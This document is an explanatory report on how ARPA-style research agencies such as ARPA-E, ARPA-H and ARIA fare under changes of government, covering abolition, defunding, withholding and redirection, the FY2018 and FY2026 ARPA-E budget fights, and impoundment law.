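# Political survival of ARPA-style research agencies across changes of government

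## What an ARPA-style agency is and what can happen to it when the government changes

An ARPA-style agency is a public research funder modeled on DARPA, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. Its program managers serve limited terms and choose, steer and stop high-risk projects. President Eisenhower's administration founded DARPA, then called ARPA, in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. DARPA's projects contributed to the internet, stealth aircraft and the Global Positioning System, and other departments and countries have copied its design. The United States has ARPA-E for energy and ARPA-H for health, and the United Kingdom has the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

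ARPA-style agencies back work that may take ten years to produce results, and they expect much of it to fail. Governments change more often than that. A new president or prime minister inherits a predecessor's agency, with a list of stopped projects and few finished ones, and may see good reason to close it or turn it to other purposes. This is a problem for any field that needs many years to produce results, including AI safety research, which aims to make AI systems reliable, controllable and unlikely to cause serious harm.

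### How the model works

ARPA-H has described its version of the model, and Congress has written parts of it into law. A program manager is a technical expert who designs and runs one funding program for a few years. Applicants for the job must already have a program in mind, and ARPA-H's *Program Manager Application* asks them for a three-page concept and up to five further ideas. The concept answers questions based on those that George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, used to judge proposals. Once hired, the manager refines the concept and takes it to the agency's director for approval, and ARPA-H then opens a short window for proposals. Each program should address a problem that ordinary research funding and private business are unlikely to solve. One current program, for example, aims to cure blindness by transplanting whole eyes.

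The manager then funds several teams at once. ARPA-H's *How We Work* describes teams competing to solve the same problem in different ways. They usually receive their awards within a year of the program's announcement. ARPA-H mostly uses "other transactions" rather than grants. These are negotiated agreements outside the standard federal grants and contracts, and they tie payment to milestones, the technical results a team must reach to receive more money. If a team misses a milestone, the manager can stop its work and move the money to a competing team.

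The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* requires a manager to review each project within 18 months of the award and before paying out more. It allows the director to restructure, expand or terminate any project or program that is not achieving its goals. Managers serve a three-year term, which can be renewed once for another three years. ARPA-H (2026) tells applicants that this short tenure is intentional because it brings in fresh perspectives. Most programs last three to five years. When a team has proved its concept, the agency's funding ends and the work passes to an investor, a company or a clinical trial.

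Most public research money is awarded very differently. *Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H)* (Sekar and Gallo, 2022) contrasts the ARPA model with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, where scientists propose their own projects and committees of peers score them. Some evidence suggests that scoring by consensus passes over risky ideas. An ARPA-style agency relies on one person's judgment instead of a committee's, so the whole agency depends on very few people.

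ARPA-H's *Congressional Justification for Appropriations Committees*, which explains its budget to Congress, shows how small the agency is. In fiscal year (FY) 2025 (October 2024 through September 2025), ARPA-H had 27 program managers against a target of 50. Its budget was $1.5 billion, or about $55 million per manager. A new director who wants to change the agency therefore has a few dozen posts to consider, and because terms last three years, each post comes up for renewal or replacement within a single presidential term.

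### Three agencies and their founders

| Agency | Founding law | Founding government | First budget | Parent department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARPA-E | America COMPETES Act (August 2007) | George W. Bush signed the law; Barack Obama's administration opened the agency in 2009 | $415 million (FY2009) | Department of Energy |
| ARPA-H | Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2022 (March 2022); a second law in December 2022 fixed its structure | Joe Biden | $1 billion (FY2022) | Department of Health and Human Services, within NIH |
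| ARIA | Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 (February 2022) | Boris Johnson (Conservative) | £800 million, planned over about four years | Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy at first; Science, Innovation and Technology by 2025–26 |

The column for founding governments leaves out some history. ARPA-E had bipartisan origins. ARPA-E's *The Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy* (2016) traces the agency to 2005, when Republican and Democratic leaders in Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, how to keep the country competitive. President George W. Bush signed the resulting law, although his administration had raised concerns about the need for a new agency, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). He left office before ARPA-E opened.

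President Biden proposed ARPA-H and asked for $6.5 billion over three years, but Congress provided $1 billion. As a compromise, the agency sits inside NIH, but its director reports to the Secretary of Health and Human Services, and the law keeps its offices off the existing NIH campuses.

The UK government's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)* (2021) promised the agency freedom from ministers in choosing research and £800 million, which the law firm Marks & Clerk said covered its first four years. The UK Parliament passed the ARIA Act on February 24, 2022, but the section on tolerating failure took effect only on January 25, 2023, after Johnson, too, had left office. The department that was to sponsor ARIA has since lost that role, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) included ARIA's £183.7 million in its budget for 2025–26.

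### How the money reaches an agency

ARPA-E's slow start illustrates three American budget terms. An *authorization* is a law that creates an agency or permits funding for it, without supplying the money. The 2007 law authorized $300 million for ARPA-E in FY2008. An *appropriation* is a law that supplies the money for a fiscal year, and Congress appropriated nothing for FY2008. A *budget request* is the president's yearly proposal to Congress, which has no legal force. The Congressional Research Service's *Advanced Research Projects Agency* recounts that Bush requested nothing for ARPA-E for FY2009 and took no steps to start it. Congress still appropriated $415 million for that year, including $400 million in the economic stimulus law of early 2009.

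An appropriation only permits an agency to spend money. An *obligation* is a binding commitment of that money, such as a signed award. ARPA-E had to obligate its stimulus funds by September 30, 2010, and could not use them for new awards after that date. *Impoundment* is when the executive delays spending or refuses to spend money that Congress has appropriated.

The amounts authorized, requested and appropriated for an agency in the same year can differ widely. For FY2026, the law authorized $500 million for ARPA-H, the president requested $945 million and Congress appropriated $1.5 billion. Anyone who read only the request would have thought that ARPA-H had lost more than a third of its budget. The appropriation can also mislead, by making an agency's funding look more secure than it is. ARPA-H aimed to obligate 60% of its funds within the first year of an appropriation but obligated 6.9%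 in FY2025. The delay does not forfeit the money by itself, since Congress can make an appropriation available for longer than a year (ARPA-H's first $1 billion stayed available until September 2024). But it leaves most of the budget without signed awards for many months, and that is the easiest part for an administration to withhold.

In Britain, the Treasury sets departments' budgets for several years at once in a *spending review*, whereas American agencies rely on yearly appropriations. *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation*, published by UKRI, the country's main public research funder, gives figures for each year to 2029–30. ARIA receives its funding as grants from a minister, who may attach conditions.

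### Why the model is politically exposed

The timing of results is bad for politicians because a program's failures show up before its successes. Suppose an administration announces a five-year program six months into a president's term. On ARPA-H's usual schedule, the teams have their awards by month 18 of the term. The first reviews come by month 36 at the latest, so any teams the manager stops at that point will have stopped before the next election. The program ends in month 78, two and a half years into the next president's term. A working treatment or power plant would come later still, and the administration that paid for the research may not get credit for it.

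Those failures are also easy to find. The UK government wrote in 2021 that it expected most of ARIA's programs might miss their aims, and the US Congress requires ARPA-H to report every year on which projects it terminated and why. People who know the model see a terminated project as a sign of discipline, and ARPA-H's director presents it to Congress that way, but a legislator looking for savings sees the same list as a record of waste. Under this pressure, an agency can keep its budget but quietly start choosing safe projects. When the government announced ARIA, the trade association techUK argued in *UK Government announces the creation of ARIA* that the agency needed broad support for its aims, or risk would be "managed out over time."

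Few voters would directly notice the loss of such an agency. ARPA-H, with about 130 staff and hundreds of funded research groups, is tiny compared with a program that pays pensions or treats patients, and the people whom a cure for blindness would help don't yet have a treatment to lose. An agency can also face political pressure over which country benefits from its work. In September 2026, Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026) reported that Kathleen Fisher, who runs ARIA, had responded to pressure from the House of Lords, the upper chamber of Parliament, by arguing that keeping science firms in the UK was not a job for ARIA alone.

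An agency is also exposed when it is closely associated with the leader who founded it. Obama announced ARPA-E in a 2009 speech and turned immediately to his plan to cap carbon emissions, so an agency with roots in both parties began work as part of one party's climate policy. Biden's budget tied ARPA-H to his Cancer Moonshot. This is probably the weakest of the four sources of exposure. ARPA-H's appropriation stayed at $1.5 billion for FY2025 and FY2026, across the change from Biden to Donald Trump, and the UK Labour government elected in 2024 kept funding ARIA, which a Conservative government had created. Association with a founder gives a successor a motive to act against an agency, but whether the successor can do so depends on the route.

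### Four outcomes

*Abolition* is the legal end of the agency. ARPA-E and ARPA-H exist by statute, so ending either requires Congress to pass a new law in a public vote. In Britain, the Act that created ARIA lets a minister dissolve it by regulation, but only after ten years and with the approval of both Houses of Parliament.

*Defunding* leaves the law in place but cuts the budget to nothing, or to so little that the agency cannot start new programs. ARPA-E spent its first year and a half with a statute but no money or staff.

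*Withholding* occurs when the executive delays or refuses to spend money that the legislature has already approved. In the United States this is called impoundment. The agency still looks healthy in the budget tables while its teams wait for awards to be signed.

*Redirection* means changing an agency's leaders, priorities or programs while the agency continues. It needs no budget vote and often no new law. At ARPA-H, the president appoints the director, the director sets the priorities and appoints the program managers, and the managers choose the projects.

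The four are worth distinguishing because a defense against one may not work against another. A statute that makes an agency hard to abolish does not guarantee its funding, and even a well-funded agency can lose a particular line of research. An invented case illustrates the last point.

A hypothetical agency has $400 million a year and rules like ARPA-H's. In year one, a program manager begins a ten-year effort to find ways to prove, before anyone switches an AI system on, that it will stay within set limits. She plans two five-year programs. The first, with $60 million for six teams, will develop the mathematics on small systems, and the second will make it work on large ones.

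An election in year three brings in a new government that likes the agency. It leaves the statute alone, raises the budget to $420 million and pays it out in full. It also appoints a new director, who cares most about domestic manufacturing. The manager's three-year term ends and the director does not renew it. Her successor, who won the job with a pitch about factory robots, has little interest in proofs. At the next review he stops three teams that have missed their milestones, as the rules allow. The other three finish in year five with promising results on small systems. Nobody proposes the second program, and by year six most of the researchers have taken jobs elsewhere.

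This agency's ten-year effort ended after five years, before the part that would have been useful began. Yet on paper the agency has had an excellent few years, because it still exists, its budget has grown and the executive has withheld none of its funding.

Nobody in this case broke a rule, which makes redirection hard to see and harder to forbid. ARPA-style agencies are supposed to stop teams and replace managers. The effort might have ended without any election, since no single program or manager at such an agency lasts ten years, and a second program always needs a new decision. In a description of its principles that the Congressional Research Service reproduces, DARPA says that each project's end is final, that a follow-on is a completely fresh decision, and that "the fact of prior investment is irrelevant."

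## Requests to close ARPA-E and how Congress decided its budget

The first Trump administration asked Congress to close ARPA-E in 2017 and again in 2018. Congress refused, and for FY2018 it gave the agency more money than in any year since its start-up funding in 2009. This is good evidence that an American ARPA-style agency can outlast a president who wants to close it. The second Trump administration has proposed the less drastic step of keeping ARPA-E on about $200 million a year. The agency has already lost more funding under this proposal than it did under the requests to close it.

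### The FY2018 budget from request to law

A budget request goes to both the House of Representatives and the Senate. Each chamber has an appropriations committee, whose energy and water subcommittee drafts the yearly bill that funds the Department of Energy, including ARPA-E. The full committee amends the draft and votes on it at a meeting called a markup. Negotiators from the two chambers settle on one text, which both must pass before it goes to the president. Either chamber can therefore propose to end an agency's funding, but the other has to agree.

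Congress finished the FY2017 budget in the spring of 2017, with the fiscal year already under way. Ambrose (2017), in *Final FY17 Appropriations*, reported that ARPA-E received $306 million, 5.2% more than the year before. The Trump administration had already made clear that it wanted to eliminate the agency. On May 18, days before the administration's FY2018 budget request was due, six Republican senators wrote to the president and asked him to maintain the Department of Energy's research funding. Two of them had direct power over that funding. Lamar Alexander of Tennessee chaired the Senate's energy and water appropriations subcommittee, and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska chaired the committee that writes the department's authorizations.

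The administration asked Congress to close ARPA-E, and House appropriators agreed. *Standoff Looms Between House and Senate over DOE R&D Funding* (Thomas, 2017) describes their draft bill of June 2017, which gave the agency no money. Closing ARPA-E was the only research cut in Thomas's account that the House appropriators accepted in full. The president had asked for a 17% cut to the Office of Science, which funds the Department of Energy's basic research, but they kept its budget level. He had asked for cuts of 31% to 58% to the fossil, nuclear and electricity offices, and they cut each by 5%. They cut the renewable energy office by 47%, less than the 70% he wanted.

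On July 20 the Senate committee instead approved, by a vote of 30 to 1, a bill with $330 million for ARPA-E, an increase of 7.8%. In its report on the bill, quoted in *Senate Spending Bill Boosts DOE Office of Science, ARPA-E, and NNSA* (Ambrose, 2017), the committee rejected the "short-sighted proposal" to close the agency and told the department not to use any appropriated money to plan or carry out the closure. It also told the department to keep approving ARPA-E's new calls for proposals, because the department was holding up some of the agency's money that year.

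The second instruction matters because an administration that expects to win the budget dispute can start closing an agency before Congress votes. It can stop hiring and let programs lapse, so few people may be left to spend the money when it arrives. Instructions in a committee report are not legally binding, though Ambrose noted that agencies typically follow them.

The senators had less to spend on civilian programs than the year before, and ARPA-E's increase came partly at the expense of other programs. Alexander said at the markup that his subcommittee had ended the US contribution to ITER, the international fusion reactor in France, which saved $50 million, and had accepted the administration's proposal to end a loan program for energy projects. He said the savings had gone to higher-priority research. The same bill cut the department's applied energy offices by 8%.

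Negotiators now had to reconcile proposals of $330 million and zero. Early in 2018 the two parties agreed to raise the legal caps on federal spending, which gave the negotiators more money to divide. The final agreement gave ARPA-E $353 million, 15% above FY2017 and more than either chamber had proposed, according to *Final FY18 Appropriations* (Thomas, 2018). It included no explanation about the agency. But a joint statement published with the law gave the committees' reports the same weight as the statement itself, except where it specifically overruled them, so the Senate's ban on planning a closure probably stood.

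ARPA-E benefited in this round because a senior member of the president's own party controlled the Senate's draft and wanted to keep the agency, and because Congress then had extra money to spend. The senators had committed to an increase before the caps rose, so the agency would very likely have survived without the extra money. It is much less clear that its budget would still have grown, since a compromise between $330 million and nothing could easily have reduced it.

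### Should industry pay?

The administration's argument was mainly about who should pay for energy research. It wanted the department to concentrate on early-stage work and leave later stages to companies, and it counted ARPA-E among the programs that private money should replace. This position is reasonable for some energy research. A company that expects to sell a better battery has good reason to pay for developing it, and if the government pays instead, taxpayers spend money that shareholders would have spent.

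The usual reply is that companies underinvest in research when the risk is high and other people share the benefit. Suppose a project costs $10 million and has a one-in-ten chance of producing $200 million in benefits for the whole economy. Its expected value is $20 million, twice its cost. But a company cannot keep all of that gain, because rivals copy the idea and customers get lower prices. If it keeps 30%, its expected return is $6 million, and it will sensibly turn the project down. If it could keep 60%, its expected return would be $12 million, and it would go ahead without public money. The administration's argument is right about projects where companies can keep enough of the gain to justify the investment, so an agency that wants to do some good has to find projects where companies cannot.

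Norm Augustine, who co-chaired a business group called the American Energy Innovation Council, made a practical version of this reply at ARPA-E's yearly summit in 2018. According to ASME's *ARPA-E Summit Opens Amid Budget Uncertainty*, he cited a finding that 80% of chief executives would cut research to meet a quarterly revenue target. He added that energy technology, once out of the laboratory, is expensive to build at full size and must then enter heavily regulated markets. Augustine was not neutral, since he had contributed to the National Academies study that recommended creating the agency. His figure shows that companies cut research under pressure, but not that they would cut the particular projects ARPA-E picks, or that ARPA-E picks good ones. The National Academies' reviews of the agency address that last question.

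A larger weakness in the administration's case is that ARPA-E was doing much of what the administration said the department ought to do, if Taxpayers for Common Sense describes the agency correctly. The group campaigns against wasteful federal spending and is unlikely to favor energy subsidies, but its *Congress Cuts Dept of Energy Dollars Shifts IIJA Funding* describes ARPA-E's focus as early-stage research that is too early or too risky for private support.

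Critics also complained that ARPA-E duplicated the work of the department's other offices. Chris Fall, then the agency's principal deputy director, took the complaint seriously enough to tell the 2018 summit that ARPA-E needed a mission clearly distinct from theirs. But the administration's request would have ended the agency's work, not moved it to those offices.

Industry's main lobbies also asked Congress to keep funding ARPA-E, although the administration was arguing that industry should take over the cost. The US Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers and the American Petroleum Institute endorsed a bill by Eddie Bernice Johnson, a Democratic representative from Texas, to renew the agency's authorization through 2022, with funding growing faster than inflation. These groups' members stood to benefit from the awards, so their support does not prove that the money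 was well spent.

### The agency's defenders in 2017 and 2018

Alexander defended ARPA-E most directly, telling Energy Secretary Rick Perry at a June 2017 hearing that closing it was "not what we're going to do." He called the agency a big success and said it might be the country's best means of doing clean energy research. He suspected that people opposed it because they linked it with climate policy, and he argued that its purpose was much broader. This argument let fellow Republicans support the agency without appearing to support Barack Obama's climate agenda. At another hearing, Murkowski told Perry that she was a "big fan" of ARPA-E. Perry, who was there to defend the budget, said only that the department's structure was worth discussing.

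Among Democrats, Johnson went furthest, calling for ARPA-E's budget to be doubled. Her bill had 39 cosponsors, ten of them Republicans. Dianne Feinstein of California and Marcy Kaptur of Ohio, the senior Democrats on the two energy and water subcommittees, objected to the department's cuts as a whole. Kaptur worried that good ideas would stay in laboratories because they were not mature enough for companies to take over, which is close to the argument for ARPA-E. She and Feinstein also spoke at length about jobs. Kaptur cited an estimate that about 7,000 experts could lose their jobs at the national laboratories, and Feinstein listed the share of staff at risk at each of five laboratories.

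That second argument does little to help ARPA-E, which has no national laboratory of its own. For example, Rodney Frelinghuysen, the New Jersey Republican who chaired the House Appropriations Committee, praised federal research and spoke up for the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory in his home state, but his committee's draft gave ARPA-E no money. ARPA-E's support in Congress depended more on members who believed in its work, and there were fewer of them.

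The agency's leaders sought support outside Congress as well. Fall also told the 2018 summit that ARPA-E should align its priorities with Perry's goals, such as cleaner coal and carbon capture. The administration had just asked for a second time to close the agency, so the advice is understandable. A request for closure can therefore change an agency's research even if Congress rejects it. Researchers in fields the secretary doesn't care about could lose their funding as the agency tries to survive.

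### The budgets compared

The second request to close ARPA-E, for FY2019, also failed. The agency's appropriation reached $460 million in FY2025, 30% above FY2018. The table shows the two budgets before that growth and the two after it.

| Fiscal year | Previous year's appropriation | President's request | House | Senate | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY2017 | $291 million | $350 million (Obama) | $306 million | $325 million | $306 million |
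| FY2018 | $306 million | Closure (Trump) | $0 | $330 million | $353 million |
| FY2026 | $460 million | $200 million (Trump) | $350 million | $414 million | $350 million |
| FY2027 | $350 million | $200 million (Trump) | $300 million (committee) | Committee released its bill in November 2026; its announcement lists no amounts | Not settled by mid-November 2026 |

The FY2017 and FY2018 figures come from Ambrose and Thomas. The figure for Obama's request excludes another $150 million he wanted to provide outside the annual appropriations. The FY2026 figures come from two client updates by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), and the FY2027 figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026).

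In the first two rows, the president's request had little visible influence on ARPA-E's budget. The agency got $306 million when Obama requested $350 million, and $353 million when Trump asked to close it. Republicans held both chambers of Congress throughout, and they seem to have set the budget by their own judgment of the agency's value.

In FY2017 and again in FY2026, the Senate wanted a larger budget for ARPA-E than the House did, but the final amount was exactly what the House had proposed. The final amount did not match the House figure in FY2018, but that round was less ordinary because the House had proposed zero and new money became available before the budget was settled. FY2018 is therefore weak evidence that the Senate generally protects ARPA-E.

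### From closure to a smaller agency

For FY2026, the second Trump administration requested $200 million for ARPA-E, 57% less than the year before. The previous round of requests were to close the agency, but this time Congress was deciding how much to cut its budget. The House proposed $350 million, and the Senate proposed $414 million, which was still 10% below the previous year.

The Senate was also in a weaker negotiating position than in 2017, when its proposed figure had the support of a 30–1 committee vote. This time the Republican majority published the Senate's energy and water bill without a bipartisan deal, and in December 2025 Holland & Knight did not expect the committee to hold a formal markup before talks with the House began. The president signed the final law, which gave ARPA-E $350 million, on January 23, 2026.

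That is a fall of $110 million, or 23.9%. If prices rose by 3% over the year, $350 million in FY2026 would buy what about $340 million bought in FY2025, making the real fall 26%. Inflation of 2% or 4% would change that figure by less than one percentage point. The FY2026 budget is almost the same in dollars as the $353 million of FY2018, but with inflation of 3% a year it's worth about $276 million in FY2018 money, so ARPA-E can pay for roughly a fifth less research than it could after Congress rescued it.

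General austerity does not explain the cut to ARPA-E. The Congressional Research Service put the energy and water bill as a whole about 1% higher than the year before, and the Office of Science stayed at roughly $8.25 billion. *Congress Set to Finalize Science Budgets Rejecting Trump Cuts* (Zhang, 2026), published the week the House passed the package, reported that the package cut some science agencies and increased others by single-digit percentages. Its headline was fair for science as a whole but only partly true of ARPA-E, which received 75% more than the president had requested but still lost almost a quarter of its budget.

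The milder request did more damage, perhaps partly because closure is easy to oppose. A senator can reject closure outright, as Alexander did, and then count any budget that keeps the agency working as a victory. A request for $200 million leaves room to bargain, and both sides can present the result as a success. The Senate had also lost Alexander, who retired in January 2021, and Feinstein, who died in 2023. Budget conditions differed too, because the caps deal of 2018 had allowed Congress to increase almost everything at once. A simple difference in party control can be ruled out, since Republicans held the White House and both chambers in each period. Two episodes are too few to show how much each of the other causes contributed.

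An administration could also get most of a proposed cut by repeating its request, even if Congress never approved the full cut in a single year. For FY2026, the administration proposed cutting ARPA-E's budget by $260 million, or 57%, and Congress accepted $110 million of that, or about 42%. The lower budget became the starting point for FY2027, and the administration asked for $200 million again. If Congress accepted 42% of the remaining cut every year, ARPA-E would get about $287 million in FY2027, $250 million in FY2028 and $229 million in FY2029, half its FY2025 budget. These figures are an illustration, not a forecast, and the 2026 elections alone could upset the pattern.

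The administration does not seem hostile to the ARPA model itself. A White House science report recommends "expanded ARPA-like entities" and less reliance on slow peer review, according to a summary by the University of Washington's federal relations office. The FY2027 request would have raised the Department of Energy's overall budget by 11%, mostly for nuclear weapons, while cutting ARPA-E's by 43% to $200 million. The department's budget justification set aside $40 million of that for program direction, its term for staff and running costs, which left $160 million for research. According to ASME's *President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of Energy*, the request would also have redirected the agency toward the administration's priorities, including AI and fusion fuels.

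### Does Congress always protect ARPA-E?

Congress has never agreed to close ARPA-E, and in FY2018 it rejected a president's explicit request to do so. However, the agency's budget is not safe. House appropriators voted for closure in 2017. In the FY2026 round, both chambers proposed cuts, and Congress enacted the deeper of the two. That cut was also out of line with what happened to science agencies generally, so a bad year for science funding as a whole doesn't explain it.

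Congress has given ARPA-E more than Trump's administrations requested each time it has completed a budget. But exceeding the request doesn't help a research team whose program never starts. Teams need each year's budget to be able to continue the work begun under the previous one. By that measure, Congress protected ARPA-E in FY2018 but failed to in FY2026.

### Where FY2027 funding stands

The president sent Congress his FY2027 request on April 3, 2026. The House Appropriations Committee then approved $300 million for ARPA-E, a further cut of 14%, but sources disagree about the date. The Congressional Research Service says the committee approved the bill on April 22. That cannot be right, because the committee's summary for the earlier subcommittee stage, *Energy and Water Development and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026), is dated May 14. The American Public Power Association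 (APPA) reports that the full committee approved the bill 34 to 25 on May 20. This is consistent with the bill's official text, which shows that the committee reported it to the House on May 22.

ARPA-E again did worse than the programs around it. APPA calculated that the House bill would cut the department's non-defense energy programs by 8%. Taxpayers for Common Sense pointed out in *House Appropriations Committee Passes FY2027 Dept of Energy Funding Bill* that those programs would get a slight increase counting only new money, because the FY2026 total had included sums moved from earlier years. ARPA-E's cut is larger than the average by either method. Its $300 million budget would be 35% below FY2025 and, before adjusting for inflation, lower than the $306 million of FY2017.

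A dispute unrelated to energy then delayed the bill. The House committee had finished all twelve spending bills by June, but APLU's *Washington Update* (2026), from the association of public and land-grant universities, reported in July that votes by the full House had stalled. The president was refusing to sign other legislation until he got a voter identification bill, which House leaders were struggling to pass. The Senate had not published any of its spending bills, and APLU thought Democrats might prefer to wait for the November elections, hoping for a stronger position.

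Congress resorted to a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that usually keeps agencies running at about the previous year's rate. Senate appropriators announced a bipartisan deal for one on August 2, according to Roll Call's *Senate's funding patch adds Trump requests but blocks grant rule* (2026), and the House had passed a stopgap by the start of September. The resolution expires on December 11, 2026. Even at an adequate rate, a stopgap is awkward for an agency that starts new programs every year, because its managers don't know whether the full-year budget will be $350 million, $300 million or something else. A cautious director will delay the largest commitments until they do.

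The Senate committee published its energy and water bill on November 12, along with four other bills (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). McKenzie (2026), in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, found that the bills would modestly increase funding for the National Science Foundation and NASA's science programs, to which the House had been less generous. That suggests the Senate is somewhat friendlier to research than the House, as it was in 2017 and 2025, although in 2025 this made no difference to ARPA-E's funding.

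The elections may matter more. Democrats won both chambers and will take control in January 2027 (University of Washington, 2026). The outgoing Congress was hoping to finish the FY2027 bills before the stopgap expired. If it finishes them, Republicans will set ARPA-E's budget, and the $300 million in the House bill will strongly influence the negotiations. If it passes another stopgap that lasts into the new year, Democrats will write the final bill, but they will still need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

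## Withholding money that Congress has already approved

After Congress appropriates money for an agency, executive branch officials must take several more steps before a research team receives any of it. In 2017, while Congress was considering the request to close ARPA-E, the Department of Energy told the agency to withhold $91 million it already had. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that this broke the law, and the department released the money. Since 2025, the second Trump administration has withheld or canceled much larger sums elsewhere, and it disputes what the law requires.

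### How the money reaches a research team

After an appropriation becomes law, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) releases the money to the department, often in installments, in a step called apportionment. The department then allots the money to the agency, which runs a competition, chooses teams and signs awards. Signing an award obligates the money. The agency then pays the teams over several years as they do the work.

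An administration can stop the money at several points. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) can refuse to apportion it. The department can tell the agency not to sign awards, even though the money is in the agency's account, or can require every award to pass an added review. The government can also sign an award and then not pay it.

A staff shortage can also hold up approved money without anyone ordering a delay. The Federation of American Scientists' *Ongoing DOE Staff Shortages Limit Trump Energy Priorities* notes that only federal employees may award grants and obligate funds, so contractors cannot take over this work when employees leave.

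### What the Impoundment Control Act allows

Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act in 1974, after President Nixon refused to spend large sums it had appropriated. GAO's *Impoundment of the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy Appropriation* (2017) explains that the president must make appropriated money available for obligation unless the Act lets him withhold it. He can withhold money in two ways, both of which require him to send Congress a "special message" that gives the amount, the account, his reasons and the likely effects.

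A *deferral* postpones spending. The president may defer money only to prepare for contingencies, to save money through greater efficiency or changed requirements, or where another law specifically provides for it, so disliking a program is not a permitted reason. The delay must end early enough for the agency to obligate the money sensibly before it expires.

In a *rescission proposal*, the president asks Congress to cancel the money permanently. He may give any reason, including disagreement with the policy. He can withhold the money for 45 days, not counting long recesses, while Congress considers the proposal. If Congress has not passed a bill canceling the money by then, he must release it.

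GAO reviews every special message and reports to Congress any withholding that the president has not disclosed. It cannot release the money itself, but it can sue after notifying Congress and waiting 25 days, not counting long recesses.

The Act does not cover every delay. An agency may need time to redesign a program or may receive too few applications. Even bad management is not an impoundment without evidence that officials intended to withhold the money, so ARPA-H's slowness in obligating its FY2025 funds would not by itself violate the Act. The need for such evidence gives an administration that wants to slow an agency down good reason to leave no written instructions.

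### The $91 million that ARPA-E held back

In his FY2018 budget request, published on May 23, 2017, the president asked Congress to cancel $46.4 million that ARPA-E already had but had not yet obligated, and to set aside another $45 million to pay for closing the agency by mid-2019. Together these sums equaled 30% of ARPA-E's FY2017 appropriation.

OMB had apportioned all of ARPA-E's money and the department had allotted it, so the agency's accounts looked normal. But when GAO questioned ARPA-E officials after receiving an inquiry in mid-September, they said the department had told them not to obligate the $91 million, because it expected Congress to approve the request. *GAO Finds Trump Administration Illegally withheld ARPA-E Funds* (2017), from the House Science Committee's Democrats, credits a request from Eddie Bernice Johnson with prompting GAO's review.

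GAO raised its concerns with the department's lawyers on September 28. Two months later the acting general counsel replied that officials had held "limited oral conversations" about withholding the money, that the lawyers had then told them what the Act required, and that all of the money was now available.

On December 12, GAO concluded that ARPA-E had violated the Act because the president had sent no special message. A proposal in the yearly budget request is not a substitute for one. OMB's own instructions also barred agencies from withholding money merely because the budget proposed to cancel it. Since ARPA-E's money was available again, GAO did not send Congress the formal report that can lead to a lawsuit. GAO had found similar violations in 2006, when agencies held back more than $470 million from 12 programs for about two months.

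The Act worked in this case only because someone asked about the money, ARPA-E's officials answered candidly, and the department's lawyers accepted that the law applied. The Act has no penalty for officials who violate it, so a department willing to ignore GAO risks little by withholding money.

The department also delayed ARPA-E awards in 2017 by putting them through a separate review, but GAO decided that this delay was not reportable under the Act. GAO interviewed ten teams that ARPA-E had selected, and they most often mentioned possible delays to their projects and difficulty staffing them. The $91 million that GAO found the department had illegally withheld had not been assigned to any award, so withholding it threatened future programs rather than teams already selected.

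### One-year, multi-year and no-year money

GAO first contacted the department's lawyers two days before the end of the fiscal year. If ARPA-E's money had been available for only one year, any unobligated balance would have expired that weekend, and the December decision would have come too late to save it. The money did not expire because Congress had made it available "until expended," which budget officials call no-year money.

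Suppose an agency receives $120 million on October 1 and can sign $10 million of awards a month. The administration withholds all of the money for nine months, until the end of June.

| Type of money | Time left after the delay | Obligated before expiry | Expired |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year | 3 months | $30 million | $90 million |
| Two-year | 15 months | $120 million | $0 |
| No-year | No limit | $120 million | $0 |

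The agency could keep some of the one-year money from expiring by signing awards faster, but it would have to choose teams in a hurry. Late budgets leave even less time. Congress did not enact the FY2017 appropriation until May 5, 2017, so one-year money would have been available for less than five months even with no delay in releasing it.

Two-year money protects well against one long delay but not against two in a row. If the agency receives another $120 million the next October and the administration again withholds everything for nine months, $60 million of the first year's money expires. With no-year money, nothing expires, but the agency ends that second year with $180 million unobligated.

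A large balance like that is a political risk. A president can cite it as proof that the agency doesn't need more money, or ask Congress to cancel it, as in the 2017 request. No-year money also has no expiry date to force an end to a deferral, so an administration can leave it unspent for years, although GAO holds that the Act still applies to it.

A team does not get back the time it loses under any of the three types. Nine months is a quarter of a program manager's three-year term, and a typical ARPA-E program also lasts about three years.

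ARPA-E's research money is no-year money, meaning it does not expire, while its budget for staff and running costs is available for two years. In FY2026 the agency had $310 million for research and $40 million for staff and running costs, according to the Department of Energy's FY2027 budget justification, which proposes the same time limits for FY2027. ARPA-H's first $1 billion was multi-year money. Its later appropriations probably also last longer than a year, since the agency does not plan to obligate all of each one in the first year.

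### Pocket rescissions

A president can also use the 45-day period to let money expire. GAO's *What is a “Pocket Rescission” and is It Legal?* explains that in a "pocket rescission," he proposes a cancellation so close to the end of the fiscal year that the money expires before anyone can use it. If he is allowed to withhold the money for the whole 45 days, he doesn't need Congress to agree.

The administration withheld $4.9 billion of approved foreign aid in 2025, according to *Trump Unilaterally Cancels Congressionally Approved Spending on Immigration Services* (Executive Watch, 2026). On September 25, 2026, it did the same with $810 million for health, education and other programs. The fiscal year ended five days later, and the House was in recess until after the elections. Even without the recess, the 45 days Congress has to consider a rescission request would have run until November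 9. OMB also issued a new apportionment that withheld the money from the 11 affected accounts.

The White House argues that the 1974 Act permits pocket rescissions because it does not expressly prohibit them, according to Roll Call's *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026). GAO replies in *Impoundment Control Act of 1974*, a September 29 letter to congressional leaders, that the president must make the money available unless Congress completes a bill to cancel it, and that he cannot do so once the money has expired. GAO's reading is better because the White House's would require Congress's approval for most of the year but make it optional in the last six weeks, and nothing in the Act suggests such an exception.

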